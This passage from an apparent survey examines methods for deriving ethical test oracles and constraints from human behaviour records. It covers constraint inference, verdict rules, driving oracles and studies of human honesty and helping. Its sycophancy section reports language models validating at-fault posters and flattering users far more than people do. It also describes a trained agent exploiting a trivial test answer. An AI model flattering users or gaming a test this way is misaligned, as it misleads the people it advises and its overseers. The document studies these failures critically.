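More recent methods need less data on dangerous behaviour. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) avoid having an agent try forbidden behaviour. They use recordings of an expert to learn how a robot responds to its controls, then make small random changes to short stretches of those recordings and simulate the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward than the expert's actions, they treat it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

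In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and the true forbidden area averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also received recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. In five robot-control tasks, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one.

The main version of the method still requires a known reward, and its proof assumes that the expert did as well as possible within the rules. Any improvement the expert overlooked is therefore treated as prohibited. For example, a customer who doesn't know about a short cut through the bakery would seem to be following a rule against using it. Zhang and colleagues do not expect the assumption to hold exactly, so they treat higher-reward alternatives as evidence of a prohibition rather than proof.

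*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes another way to reduce the uncertainty, which is to let the algorithm choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. A tester could ask somebody to fetch an item when the shortest route goes through the storeroom. The tester might learn more from one such request than from a year of footage, but the data would come from an experiment rather than from ordinary behaviour.

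### What variety cannot remove

Even with every goal represented and known, some avoidances that are not ethical would remain.

Constraint inference can produce a false rule from a habit that everyone shares. If customers all walk round a shop in the same direction, whatever they want to buy, some will take a longer route than necessary. The method would treat the detour as evidence of a rule against walking the other way.

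Conventions are harder to exclude because people do follow them as rules. Customers put a divider behind their shopping on the checkout belt, whatever they are buying. An algorithm would find this rule along with the one against pushing children, and the inferred constraints would not show which is more serious. A tester might look at how much people give up to follow each rule, since most would skip the divider in an emergency. But this requires records of people acting when a lot is at stake, which are scarce. The tester also cannot discard all conventions. Which side of the road people drive on is arbitrary, but once everyone relies on it, driving on the other side puts lives at risk.

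Differences in ability between people and robots cause errors in both directions. Suppose a freezer topples onto a customer and nobody lifts it off because nobody is strong enough. If a robot could lift it, ethics shaping would penalise the rescue as something people never do. No customer memorises the face and purchases of everyone in the shop, but a robot could do so easily. The records cannot show whether people would refrain out of respect for privacy, because people are unable to do it in the first place.

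*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) deals with demonstrations that are slow and disjointed for a known reason. People steer the robot through a limited interface, although the robot can move quickly and fluidly. The paper's method lets the robot look for more efficient movements once the limits of the interface no longer apply. Someone applying constraint inference to the same recordings could instead conclude that moving quickly is forbidden, and would need to know about the interface to tell which interpretation is right.

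### Norms that depend on history

Some actions are right or wrong because of what happened earlier. Suppose a supermarket lends out folding trolleys, and many customers bring their own identical ones. Of 100 people at the exit with a folding trolley, 97 own it and leave, while three borrowed it and turn back to return it. If the state records only that somebody is at the exit with a trolley, Pr_H is 0.97 for leaving and 0.03 for turning back. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, a robot that usually returned its borrowed trolley would receive a penalty for returning it and a bonus for leaving with it.

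Arnold and colleagues raised this problem for inverse reinforcement learning. Their example has three states, laid out like a corridor with a room at each end. The norms require an agent that enters the corridor from one room to go on to the other. The correct action in the corridor therefore alternates, but a policy based only on the current state cannot take account of where the agent came from. They concluded that the policy will break the norms half the time.

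Half is the best such a policy can do. An agent that always goes right keeps returning from the right-hand room, so it is wrong on every visit after the first. Learning a better reward function would not help, because for any reward defined on these three states, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, so no reward can single out the correct behaviour.

Wu and Lin replied that their queue of recent records would let their method learn such norms. But the queue tracks how a population's behaviour changes over time, whereas Arnold and colleagues were concerned with what one agent did a moment ago. A queue of the last 100 people at the exit would still mix owners with borrowers.

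In the corridor, a queue can even make things worse. Suppose it holds the last 101 moves of one person who always follows the norms. The direction the person took last always leads by 51 to 50. Wu and Lin's formula with C = 0.95 gives that direction a probability of 95%, although the next correct move is in the other direction.

A better reply would have been to put the relevant history into the state. Arnold and colleagues' shoplifting example does this by recording whether the customer has paid for the trinket. They call this "moral splitting" because it divides states that look identical but differ morally. Wu and Lin's formula would work with such states, but each record in their data omits what the person did earlier. Collecting that history would require following each customer from the lending desk to the exit.

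The designer would also have to know which parts of the past matter. If each state included the full history, no state would occur twice, and there would be nothing to count. Arnold and colleagues note that one could then group histories that are morally alike, but inverse reinforcement learning does not itself provide a way to do this.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the problem with a simulated care robot. The robot had to provide care if the person's most recent signal gave consent, and stop if it withdrew consent. At each time step, the person gave either signal with a probability of 10%. The state included a signal only at the moment it occurred. After learning from 30 correct demonstrations, the robot did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps in each of 500 trials.

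A designer could fix this robot by adding one entry to the state for the person's current preference. Kasenberg and colleagues replied that knowing in advance what to add is almost the same as knowing the norm. The test provides little evidence about a robot whose designer has thought about consent, but the reply is a serious problem for ethics shaping, which is supposed to supply norms that designers forget.

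They proposed inferring explicit rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". Their software searches for short rules that the demonstrators follow much more closely than random behaviour would. This approach can in principle express the consent rule, but they expected the search to take a long time and did not report finding it.

Kasenberg and colleagues also applied the software to agents that followed no norms and only collected random rewards on a grid. In many of the 50 trials, the inferred "norms" still reproduced the agents' behaviour well. The researchers counted this as a strength because it means the method can predict agents with or without norms. But a tester trying to separate norms from goals can't assume that a rule reflects a norm just because it fits the behaviour well.

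*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combined temporal logic with the approach of Kim and colleagues. Its algorithm searches for a rule that the experts obey and earlier agents break, trains a new agent to earn reward under that rule, and then repeats both steps. In one task, the true rule was to always stay at least 0.2 units from red areas, and to stay at least 0.25 units from blue areas until reaching a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered a similar rule with distances of 0.205 and 0.267.

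The researchers then tested the learned rules in new surroundings and compared them with five other methods, including Kim and colleagues'. With one exception on one task, the other methods broke the true rule in more than 85% of episodes. Cho and colleagues' algorithm broke it least often, but when fitting a peg into a shallow hole it still did so in 63.3% of episodes, mostly by small margins.

All the methods received the measurements needed to express the true rule, such as the distance to each coloured area. In the borrowed trolley example, the equivalent would be a record of who had borrowed what, and footage of the exit does not include one.

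## Turning a human policy into a pass or fail verdict

Suppose a reliable human policy gives a 90% probability of stopping for an injured person and a 10% probability of walking on, and the robot under test drives on. The tester still needs a rule for turning those probabilities and the robot's action into a pass or fail verdict.

In 2023, Akintunde and colleagues moved from training to testing and described a process that could produce pass or fail verdicts, though they had not yet run any experiments with it. Their example is a self-driving car receiving a signal that an ambulance is approaching.

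### The 2023 framework

A test generator starts from an ethical model, such as a set of rules, and picks situations for the system under test. Some situations should make a violation clear, for example by testing whether the car gives way at all. Others should put two duties in conflict, as when the car can give way only by hitting a kerb or a road user. The tester runs the system in each situation, and a conformance analyser compares the system's behaviour with the ethical model and gives a verdict.

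Stakeholders then review a sample of the pass and fail verdicts and mark the ones they disagree with. A learning algorithm uses these objections as counterexamples to correct the ethical model, and the cycle repeats until the stakeholders accept the verdicts, even if the car still fails many tests. Each group can train its own model, so cyclists and an ambulance service might get different verdicts on the same drive. Akintunde and colleagues want the groups to discuss such differences and do not expect the software to resolve them.

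The analyser needs a formula for the comparison, and they offer a template for each of three ethical theories. In duty-based (deontological) ethics, every action has a value, and the system passes if

value of the best available action − value of the action taken ≤ ε

where ε is the tester's tolerance. In the ambulance example, not giving way is worth −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. Suppose the car can give way only by damaging another car. Giving way is then worth −0.5, so a car that blocks the ambulance falls short by 0.5 and fails. If it could give way only by hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance would be the best available action, and the car would pass. The tolerance has to be below 0.5, because otherwise a car could block the ambulance to avoid a dent and still pass.

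The consequentialist template gives a value to the effects of a whole sequence of actions. The tester weights and adds up the harm to the patient, the people in other cars and other road users. The verdict on blocking the ambulance could then depend on how ill the patient is.

For virtue ethics, the standard is an exemplar, which Akintunde and colleagues call a "robotic saint". The saint consists of a set of behaviours, each pairing what it perceived with what it did. The system passes if each of its behaviours is within ε of one of the saint's, and vice versa. Alternatively, the tester can check whether the system comes closer to the saint over longer runs.

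A human policy fits the exemplar template best, because that template needs only examples of behaviour. The other two need someone to assign values to actions or outcomes, and records of behaviour do not contain those values. Akintunde and colleagues suggest learning an idealised driver from driving logs, with accidents as examples of what not to do.

But the two-way comparison gives wrong verdicts if the set includes everything the shoppers did, because some of them walked past the injured person. Driving past then counts as acceptable for a robot because it matches what those shoppers did. A robot that always stops fails because none of its behaviour matches theirs. The tester could remove those shoppers' behaviour from the set, but would have to know already that walking on is wrong. The template also ignores frequencies, so something one person in a thousand did counts as much as something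 nearly everybody did.

### Three verdict rules

A tester who wants to use the frequencies, or to compare longer stretches of behaviour, could choose among these rules:

- **Rarity rule:** fail any action that people almost never take in that state.
- **Frequency rule:** run the system many times in the same state and fail it if its frequencies differ from people's by more than chance would explain.
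- **Sequence rule:** fail a run if no recorded sequence of human actions is close to it.

The rarity rule gives a verdict after a single action. But with a threshold of 5%, it passes a robot that drives past the injured person every time, because 10% of people walk on. A threshold of 15% would fail that robot, but also one that did something kind that only 12% of people do.

Rare actions also add up over a long test. If people do something rare in 3% of situations, a robot that behaved exactly as they do would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 100 situations. The tester could set a much lower threshold, but would need more records to apply it. If none of twelve recorded shoppers walked on, the true share who do could still be as high as 22% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The tester would need 59 shoppers without an exception to bring that limit below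 5%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

The frequency rule needs repeated runs. Suppose the tester puts the robot in front of an injured person 100 times. A robot that drives on as often as people walk on will do so about 10 times, but sometimes 13 or 14 by chance. It will drive on 16 or more times in 4% of tests, so the tester could fail any robot that does so. With that cut-off, a robot that drives on 20% of the time would fail 87% of tests, but one that drives on 15% of the time would fail only 43%.

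To choose the number of runs in advance, let p be the share of people who walk on and q the share of runs in which the robot drives on. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a standard approximation is

n ≈ ((1.645·√(p(1 − p)) + 0.842·√(q(1 − q))) / (q − p))²

With p = 0.10, the tester needs about 70 runs if q is 0.20, about 250 if it is 0.15, and nearly 1,500 if it is 0.12.

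This calculation treats the human figure as exact. If one of twelve recorded shoppers walked on, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from under 1% to 38%, and more robot runs cannot narrow it. Repeating an identical simulation also adds no information if the robot's software always makes the same choice. The tester then has to vary details such as the position of the trolleys, and decide which variations still count as the same state.

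The sequence rule is useful when each step looks normal but the combination does not. In the folding-trolley example, a robot that borrows a trolley and leaves with it takes two common actions, but no recorded person took them together.

Closeness is hard to measure. Suppose the distance between two runs is the number of steps, out of 20, in which they differ. A robot that copies a helpful shopper in everything except calling staff is one step away. A robot that calls staff but arrives through a different aisle might be six steps away. With ε = 2, the tester would pass the robot that didn't call staff and fail the one that did. Akintunde and colleagues would base the distance on the values of the actions, so that a missing call could count for more than a change of aisle. But then somebody has to supply those values, and the records were supposed to make that unnecessary.

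The table applies the rules to five robots chosen because they are hard to judge. It assumes 100 runs, a rarity threshold of 5%, a distance measure that ignores the choice of aisle, and records in which nobody fetched a defibrillator.

| What the robot does | Rarity rule | Frequency rule | Sequence rule | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives past the injured person every time | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
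| Drives past 10% of the time | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Always stops and calls staff | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Always fetches a defibrillator for a person whose heart has stopped | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Borrows a trolley and leaves with it | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The robot that drives past an injured person 10% of the time passes under every rule, because it does so exactly as often as people do. If such robots met 1,000 injured people, they would leave about 100 of them on the floor.

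### Agents that behave better than people

The robot that always stops fails the frequency rule because people sometimes walk on. If 10% of people walk on, 36 runs in which the robot stops every time are enough to show a significant difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

The tester can avoid this false alarm by failing the robot only if it drives on more often than people do. Regulators of automated vehicles similarly require a vehicle to do at least as well as a reference human driver. But the tester has to know which behaviour is better, and the frequencies do not show this. If 60% of shoppers call staff and 40% kneel to help, a robot that always kneels is no worse than one that always calls. Under the majority assumption, more calling would be better simply because it is more common.

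The defibrillator case is harder because the robot did something people did not do at all, rather than more of something they did. Perhaps people did not know where the defibrillator was, while the robot has a map. To the tester, the robot's action looks the same as any other action missing from the records, including a harmful one.

When an action is unprecedented, the analyser could withhold its verdict and ask the framework's stakeholders instead of failing the action. They would probably approve of the defibrillator, and the learning algorithm could then add it to the ethical model. This takes much less human effort than asking people to judge every run. But the stakeholders also need to see some of the pass verdicts, or nobody will object to the robot that drives past 10% of the time.

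The opposite error is also possible, because an action that is right for a person may be wrong for a machine. Dennis and colleagues make this point when discussing benchmarks, and they want a benchmark to allow a range of acceptable outcomes. For example, a shopper might gently turn an injured person onto their side, but few people would want a shopping robot to try this with an arm built to lift groceries.

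### Testing an agent against its own training data

Suppose the only footage comes from the night shift, when 40% of shoppers walked past an injured person, compared with 10% over the whole day. A robot trained on this footage learns to drive past 40% of the time. A tester who uses the same footage expects 40% and will probably pass the robot, whether the test has 100 runs or 100,000. With daytime records, the tester would almost certainly fail it within 100 runs.

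Training the robot on half of the footage and testing it on the other half does not solve this problem, because both halves come from the night shift. It only shows whether the robot has learned accidental details of the half it trained on. A failure on the training data is more informative than a pass, since it means the training did not work.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) shows why separate standards are useful. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios in which a car cannot avoid a collision and must keep its course, swerve left or swerve right. A codebook defined the correct answer under each of two ethical theories. The utilitarian answer was the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The Kantian answer was always to keep going straight, because the codebook treated swerving into somebody as using that person as a means.

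A program that ignored the scenario and always answered "keep course" would therefore score 100% on the Kantian test. The trained agent learned to do this, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not evidence of Kantian reasoning. They used the test only to check that the training software worked. Testers can guard against this problem by first running the oracle on a program that always does the same thing. If that program passes, a pass for the real system means very little.

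The utilitarian test was harder. The correct action was to keep course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40. The researchers trained an agent mainly on the preferences of two people who compared pairs of outcomes. It scored 42.5% on held-out scenarios, although always swerving left would be correct in half of the full set. When they trained the agent without human feedback, on a reward they had designed, its accuracy reached 90.3%.

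Mbrice and colleagues concluded that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most lives, and that the agent had learned "human ethics as humans practice it". The evidence for this is thin. There were only two raters, and the agent never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, which looks more like failed training than a moral outlook. The paper describes the reward model as overfitting to noise in the preferences. The researchers noticed the problem only because they scored the agent against the codebook. The agent would have appeared to do well if they had scored it with the reward model used to train it.

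### Tests of driving systems

The best error rates for an oracle based on human standards come from research on driving quality. For *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021), Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella found 126 metrics in studies of human drivers, such as variation in speed and distance from the centre of the lane. They kept 26, excluding metrics that involved other vehicles, pedestrians or traffic signs, which their simulator could not provide, and metrics that needed a target value or appeared only once in the studies.

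They then asked 63 people with driving licences to rate short videos of a simulated car on a five-point scale. Of the 26 metrics, 25 correlated significantly with the ratings on at least one of three tracks, and 13 did so across all tracks together. Some correlations were inconsistent between tracks. For example, a larger average steering angle went with worse ratings on one track (a correlation of −0.55) and better ratings on another (0.47). Agreement among the raters was only fair on most questionnaires, and the researchers excluded two on which it was slight.

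To turn the metrics into an oracle, the researchers gave each one a threshold and failed a section of track if any metric exceeded its threshold. They chose the thresholds using a driving network called DAVE-2 and deliberately damaged copies of it. They then tested the oracle on another network, Chauffeur, and 33 damaged copies of it. They left out copies that crashed or crossed the lines, since these would have been easy to detect.

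With two metrics, the oracle detected all 33 damaged copies and raised false alarms in 7% of track sections when the undamaged Chauffeur drove. With seven metrics, it detected 24 copies (73%) and raised no false alarms.

The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers counted a damaged copy as detected if it triggered an alarm in at least one section. The undamaged Chauffeur would also have failed by that standard, since it triggered alarms in two sections. The 73% figure is more meaningful, but it was the best result without false alarms among 28 reported settings, so a new test might give a lower one.

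The researchers chose one set of thresholds for seven metrics so that it produced no false alarms on the DAVE-2 network. On a different network, Chauffeur, the same thresholds produced false alarms in 39% of sections. An oracle based on one town's drivers might likewise raise false alarms about a car that drives acceptably but in a different style.

None of these metrics measures ethics, because a car that stayed in the centre of its lane and drove smoothly past an injured cyclist would score well on all of them.

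Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2023), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, studied a simpler oracle that fails a car only if it leaves its lane. A car that stays in its lane while driving through a red light therefore passes. They asked 50 people to rate the safety of simulated drives. On average, people rated the passing drives as safer than the failing ones. People also felt significantly safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard. Obstacles significantly affected the ratings of drives where the car left its lane, but not the ratings of other drives. A tester who uses ratings as an oracle therefore has to show every system to people in the same way.

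Tang, Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing ethics in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). They used metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a system's behaviour should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the situation. In the supermarket, a tester could replace an injured person in a suit with one in dirty clothes and check that the robot responds the same way. This requires no human policy, and could even expose a fault in one if shoppers help some people more readily than others.

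Tang and colleagues' four relations require a car to treat people equally whatever their age or gender, to hit an animal rather than a person, to minimise casualties, and to favour pedestrians who obey traffic rules. They took these partly from the Moral Machine and other surveys, and partly from the German ethics commission. Participants in dilemma experiments usually save children, but Tang's team followed the commission and counted unequal treatment by age as a fault.

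The evidence on obeying traffic rules came from a survey in which 86% of people chose to hit a girl crossing on red rather than an elderly woman crossing on green. But the girl was straight ahead, and the car had to swerve to hit the woman. Some people may have chosen the girl to avoid swerving, so the 86% does not show how much people cared about the traffic light.

Tang and colleagues tried the method on the driving system built into a commercial simulator, at speeds such as 100 km/h so that the car could not stop in time. The system tended to hit a girl in the left lane rather than a woman straight ahead, and in another scenario it hit a pedestrian rather than a boar. They give these as examples, without error rates. To show unequal treatment, the tester would also have to swap the woman and the girl, because a car that always steers left will hit whoever is in that lane.

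SEED-SET (Parashar and colleagues, 2026) is mainly a method for choosing which situations to test. It picks new situations that would give more information about outcomes and preferences, or that match the stakeholder's criteria. In a test on a power grid, the researchers used GPT-4o as the stakeholder and told it to put serving neglected areas first and cost second. They scored the results with their own formula, coverage of those areas minus half the cost.

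SEED-SET found up to twice as many of the best test cases as other methods. This shows that it can search efficiently for what the researchers asked for, but not that real stakeholders would agree with the result. It also scores outcomes rather than marking them pass or fail, so a tester would still have to choose a cut-off.

### Chatbots and Reddit verdicts

One comparison of language models with ordinary people's moral verdicts uses r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 posts whose posters the forum had judged at fault and 2,000 whose posters it had not, taking the top comment as the verdict. Eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the at-fault cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. In one case, GPT-4o praised the good intentions of someone who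 had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins.

The verdicts record what people say about someone else's conduct, so they are not ordinary human data in Wu and Lin's sense. The models also judged conduct rather than acting themselves. Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that can say revenge pornography is wrong but may still make it when asked.

The expanded version of the study, *ELEPHANT* (2026), covered eleven models and scored several kinds of flattery in much the same way as the frequency rule:

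score = share of the model's replies that flatter − share of people's replies that flatter

A score of zero means the model flatters as often as people do. On general requests for advice, the models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies and people in 22%, which gives a score of 50 percentage points. A model that flatters less than people gets a negative score but does not fail, because the researchers decided in advance that flattering more was worse.

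People are not a perfect standard here either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used the same benchmark to follow models through training, and also scored the human replies. When the forum had judged a post's author to be at fault, people offered validation in 6.7% of replies but accepted the author's framing of the situation in 64.6%. A model could therefore accept the author's framing in nearly two-thirds of its replies and still score zero.

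A model that disagrees with the forum might be flattering the poster, or it might have different moral standards. To separate these explanations, the researchers took 1,591 posts where the forum had judged the poster not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. On average, the models cleared both sides in 48% of cases. Even an unusual moral standard, applied consistently, would rarely clear both sides, so much of the disagreement with the forum is probably flattery.

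Rewriting the posts introduced new errors. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewritten story leaves out what the poster did wrong, a model can reasonably judge that neither side was at fault. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate of flattery by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial.

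## How often people do the right thing

Comparing a machine with people is useful only if people set a good standard. Researchers can check part of Wu and Lin's majority assumption by observing what people do when they are free to choose whether to be honest, help others or obey the law. The share who do the right thing varies widely, and in several cases it is close to one half, the point at which the recommendation from Wu and Lin's formula changes.

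### Conflicts caught on camera

In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. They counted bystanders as intervening for making calming gestures, holding back an aggressor, consoling a victim or giving practical help to someone who was hurt. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. They found no evidence that this rate differed between the three countries, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

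This figure is calculated per conflict, but a human policy is based on how many people take each action. The average conflict had 16.29 bystanders, of whom 3.76 (about 23%) intervened, so Pr_H would be about 0.23 for intervening and 0.77 for standing by. A robot using Wu and Lin's formula would stand by, because the formula gives almost all the probability to the most common action.

Both figures can be true because a crowd contains many possible helpers. If each of 16 bystanders independently had a 14% chance of intervening, at least one would intervene in 91% of conflicts (1 − 0.86¹⁶). In the footage, each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.10.

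The bystanders who did nothing may not have behaved badly. Once three people are holding an aggressor back, a fourth may only get in the way. The 23% figure mixes bystanders who were present when nobody had helped with people who arrived after others had stepped in. A tester who wants to know how a robot should treat an injured person whom nobody has helped needs records of the first group.

The result also depends on the kind of record. According to Philpot and colleagues, one earlier study of official case files found that a bystander had tried to mediate in 10.8% of assaults, while another found intervention in 73.8%. Observers in bars reported rates between 26.2% and 39.5%. Philpot and colleagues suspect that files and eyewitnesses miss many interventions. But their own study used a broad definition of intervention, which they acknowledge may be too inclusive, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national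 CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*. Their footage came from areas with many bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders may have been drinking.

### Honesty when lying pays

In a common experiment on honesty, participants roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. Researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce.

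Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They concluded that people "lie surprisingly little". On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die roll paid its number in dollars, honest participants would earn $3.50 on average, and participants who always claimed a six would earn $6. At the rate found in these studies, real participants would earn about $4.13 on average.

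These experiments are some of the best evidence for the majority assumption, but a human policy estimated from the reports could still recommend lying. Suppose a quarter of participants always report a six and the rest tell the truth, which would also give an average of $4.13. Out of 800 people, about 300 would report a six and about 100 would report each of the other numbers. The records contain the reports but not the rolls, so the formula would recommend reporting a six whatever the die showed. If the records included the rolls, it would recommend telling the truth, because three-quarters of the people who rolled a two reported a two.

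Abeler and colleagues found that people tell the truth mainly because they prefer to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive gives a tester some reason for caution, because people may be less honest where a lie would not look suspicious. However, several studies have found that cheating in this experiment correlates with cheating outside the laboratory.

*The truth about lies* (2019) covers a wider range of tasks, with 44,050 choices from 565 experiments. Besides die rolls and coin flips, it includes matrix tasks, where participants can exaggerate how many puzzles they solved, and sender-receiver games, where one player can profit by misleading another. A lie that costs another player money is closer to most ethical problems than a misreported die roll. The paper describes earlier findings on when people are dishonest as partly unclear and even contradictory, so a tester should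 hesitate to apply a rate from one task to another.

### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested people who did not know they were in a study, unlike the participants in those experiments. Research assistants walked into banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities across 40 countries and handed an employee a wallet they said they had found in the street. The 17,303 wallets were transparent card cases. Each held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address, and some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

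Employees contacted the owner in 40% of cases when the wallet held no money and in 51% when it did. Average rates by country ranged from 14% to 76%. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Across these three countries, the rate rose from 46% without money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

A hotel-desk robot that learned from these records would behave oddly. If it learned from a hundred wallets of each kind, reported at the worldwide rates, it would ignore an empty wallet, while the formula would give a 99.7% probability to reporting one with $13.45 in it. If it learned from each country's data separately, it would report lost wallets in some countries and ignore them in others. Cohn and colleagues found that differences in national wealth explained little of this variation between countries.

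Scientific American points out that the experiment cannot show what passers-by do with wallets they find themselves. Ethics Unwrapped's *Lost Wallet Found Honesty* suggests that the employees may have followed an example, since they had just watched a stranger hand in a wallet instead of keeping it. If so, the rates could be lower when a finder is alone.

### Drivers at crossings

In *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014), three Black men and three White men took turns waiting at a marked crossing in Portland, Oregon. The men were in their twenties, had similar builds and wore identical clothes. The first driver stopped in 52.3% of the 88 trials.

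Black men waited 32% longer than White men, and about twice as many cars passed them (2.02 on average, compared with 0.98). Both differences were statistically significant. The first driver stopped for 55.6% of White men and 48.8% of Black men, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53).

Wu and Lin's formula would turn even this uncertain difference into opposite instructions. The percentages correspond to 25 of 45 trials with White men and 21 of 43 with Black men. If the state included the pedestrian's race, the formula with C = 0.95 would give stopping a probability of over 99.9999% for a White man and 5% for a Black man. A designer would not include race on purpose, but a neural network trained on camera images could learn to detect it.

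The study had only three men in each group, so some of the difference could come from how individuals stood or looked at drivers. *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017) followed it up at another site in Portland, with women as well as men. Before the city marked the crossing, drivers rarely stopped for anybody, and race and gender made little difference. After the city added stripes, signs and a stop line, drivers stopped far more often but were less likely to stop for Black pedestrians and for men. Oregon law treats every intersection as a crossing, marked or not, so a car trained on records from before the change would have learned to ignore an existing legal duty.

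*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) describes a similar experiment in Las Vegas with one Black woman and one White woman. At a crossing in a high-income neighbourhood, the first car in the nearest lane yielded 51.5% of the time while the woman waited at the kerb.

Drivers were more likely to yield once the woman was in the road. JBHE's *UNLV Study Finds That Motorists Are Less Likely to Yield* (2017) reports that 20.6% of drivers failed to yield to the Black woman in the crossing and 2.9% to the White woman. A car following a human policy would yield to both women, but the policy would treat failing to yield as rare only for the White woman. Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks* (2017) reports no significant difference in the low-income neighbourhood, where the speed limit was 35 mph instead of 45. The experiment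 used only one woman of each race, so it cannot separate the effect of race from other differences between the two women.

### People in a hurry

The experiment closest to the supermarket case is from 1973. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The researchers had told some students that they were late, some that they should leave now to be on time, and others that they had a few minutes to spare.

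Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those who were just on time and 10% of those who were late. Some of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger. They did not help significantly more often than the others, although such a small experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

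A human policy would therefore recommend helping only when there is time to spare. That recommendation is based on just eight students, five of whom helped. If two of those five had not helped, most students at every level of hurry would have failed to help.

In a 1978 follow-up by Batson and other colleagues, hurry mattered mainly when students believed the researcher badly needed them to arrive. Some of the seminary students may likewise have walked on because they felt obliged to the person waiting for them. That would make their behaviour easier to excuse, but it would not make it a better model for a robot fetching milk.

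The shopping robot loses a point for every second it takes, so it is always under time pressure. A careful tester would compare it with shoppers under similar pressure. If those shoppers behave like the students, they will be the least likely to stop.

### The reversal at one half

British speed statistics cover far more people than any of these experiments. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) come from automatic counters on roads where traffic flows freely, away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras. The counters record how fast drivers choose to go when little prevents them from speeding.

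The table treats each driver as choosing between exceeding the limit and keeping to it, and gives the formula's recommendation for a large number of drivers.

| Cars observed | Share over the limit | Formula's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph roads, 2018 | 51% | Exceed the limit |
| 30 mph roads, 2024 | 43% | Keep to the limit |
| 30 mph roads by day, 2024 | 42% | Keep to the limit |
| 30 mph roads by night, 2024 | 56% | Exceed the limit |
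| 20 mph roads in England, 2024 | 76% | Exceed the limit |
| Motorways, 2020 | 51% | Exceed the limit |
| Motorways, 2024 | 44% | Keep to the limit |
| Single carriageways with a 60 mph limit, 2024 | 9% | Keep to the limit |

The 76% figure comes from a few through roads, and the department warns that they do not represent 20 mph roads in general.

Between 2018 and 2024, the share of drivers speeding on 30 mph roads fell by eight percentage points, a modest change in behaviour that completely reverses the formula's advice. If a share p of n drivers exceeds the limit, the two counts differ by n(2p − 1). With C = 0.95, the formula then gives

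Pr_H(exceed) = 1 / (1 + 19^(−n(2p − 1)))

For 100 drivers, the formula gives 99.7% when p is 0.51 and 0.3% when p is 0.49. As the tester records more drivers, the result approaches 100% for any p above 0.5 and 0% for any p below 0.5.

When about half of drivers speed, chance can decide the advice. If 51% of all drivers speed, about 38% of random samples of 100 drivers will contain a majority who keep to the limit, as will about 25% of samples of 1,000. Changing which roads are measured can also change the advice. The Department for Transport (2023) first reported that 50% of cars on 30 mph roads were speeding in 2022. The later edition, based on a revised set of counters, gives 47% for the same year.

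Drivers also influence one another, so their votes are not independent. *American Drivers Think Speeding Is Okay Because Everyone Else Is Doing It* (Chemello, 2026) describes drivers who use other people's speeding to justify their own. Goddard and colleagues suspected that when one car at the Portland crossing passed a Black pedestrian, the drivers behind may have copied it.

The frequency estimate avoids the sudden reversal, since it only moves from 0.51 to 0.43. But with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, ethics shaping would give no penalty or bonus for either action in any row of the table, though it would penalise more extreme behaviour. In 2024, only 4% of cars on 30 mph roads were more than 10 mph over the limit, so an oracle that failed actions with a frequency below 5% would fail a car doing 45 mph there but pass one that always drove at 35.

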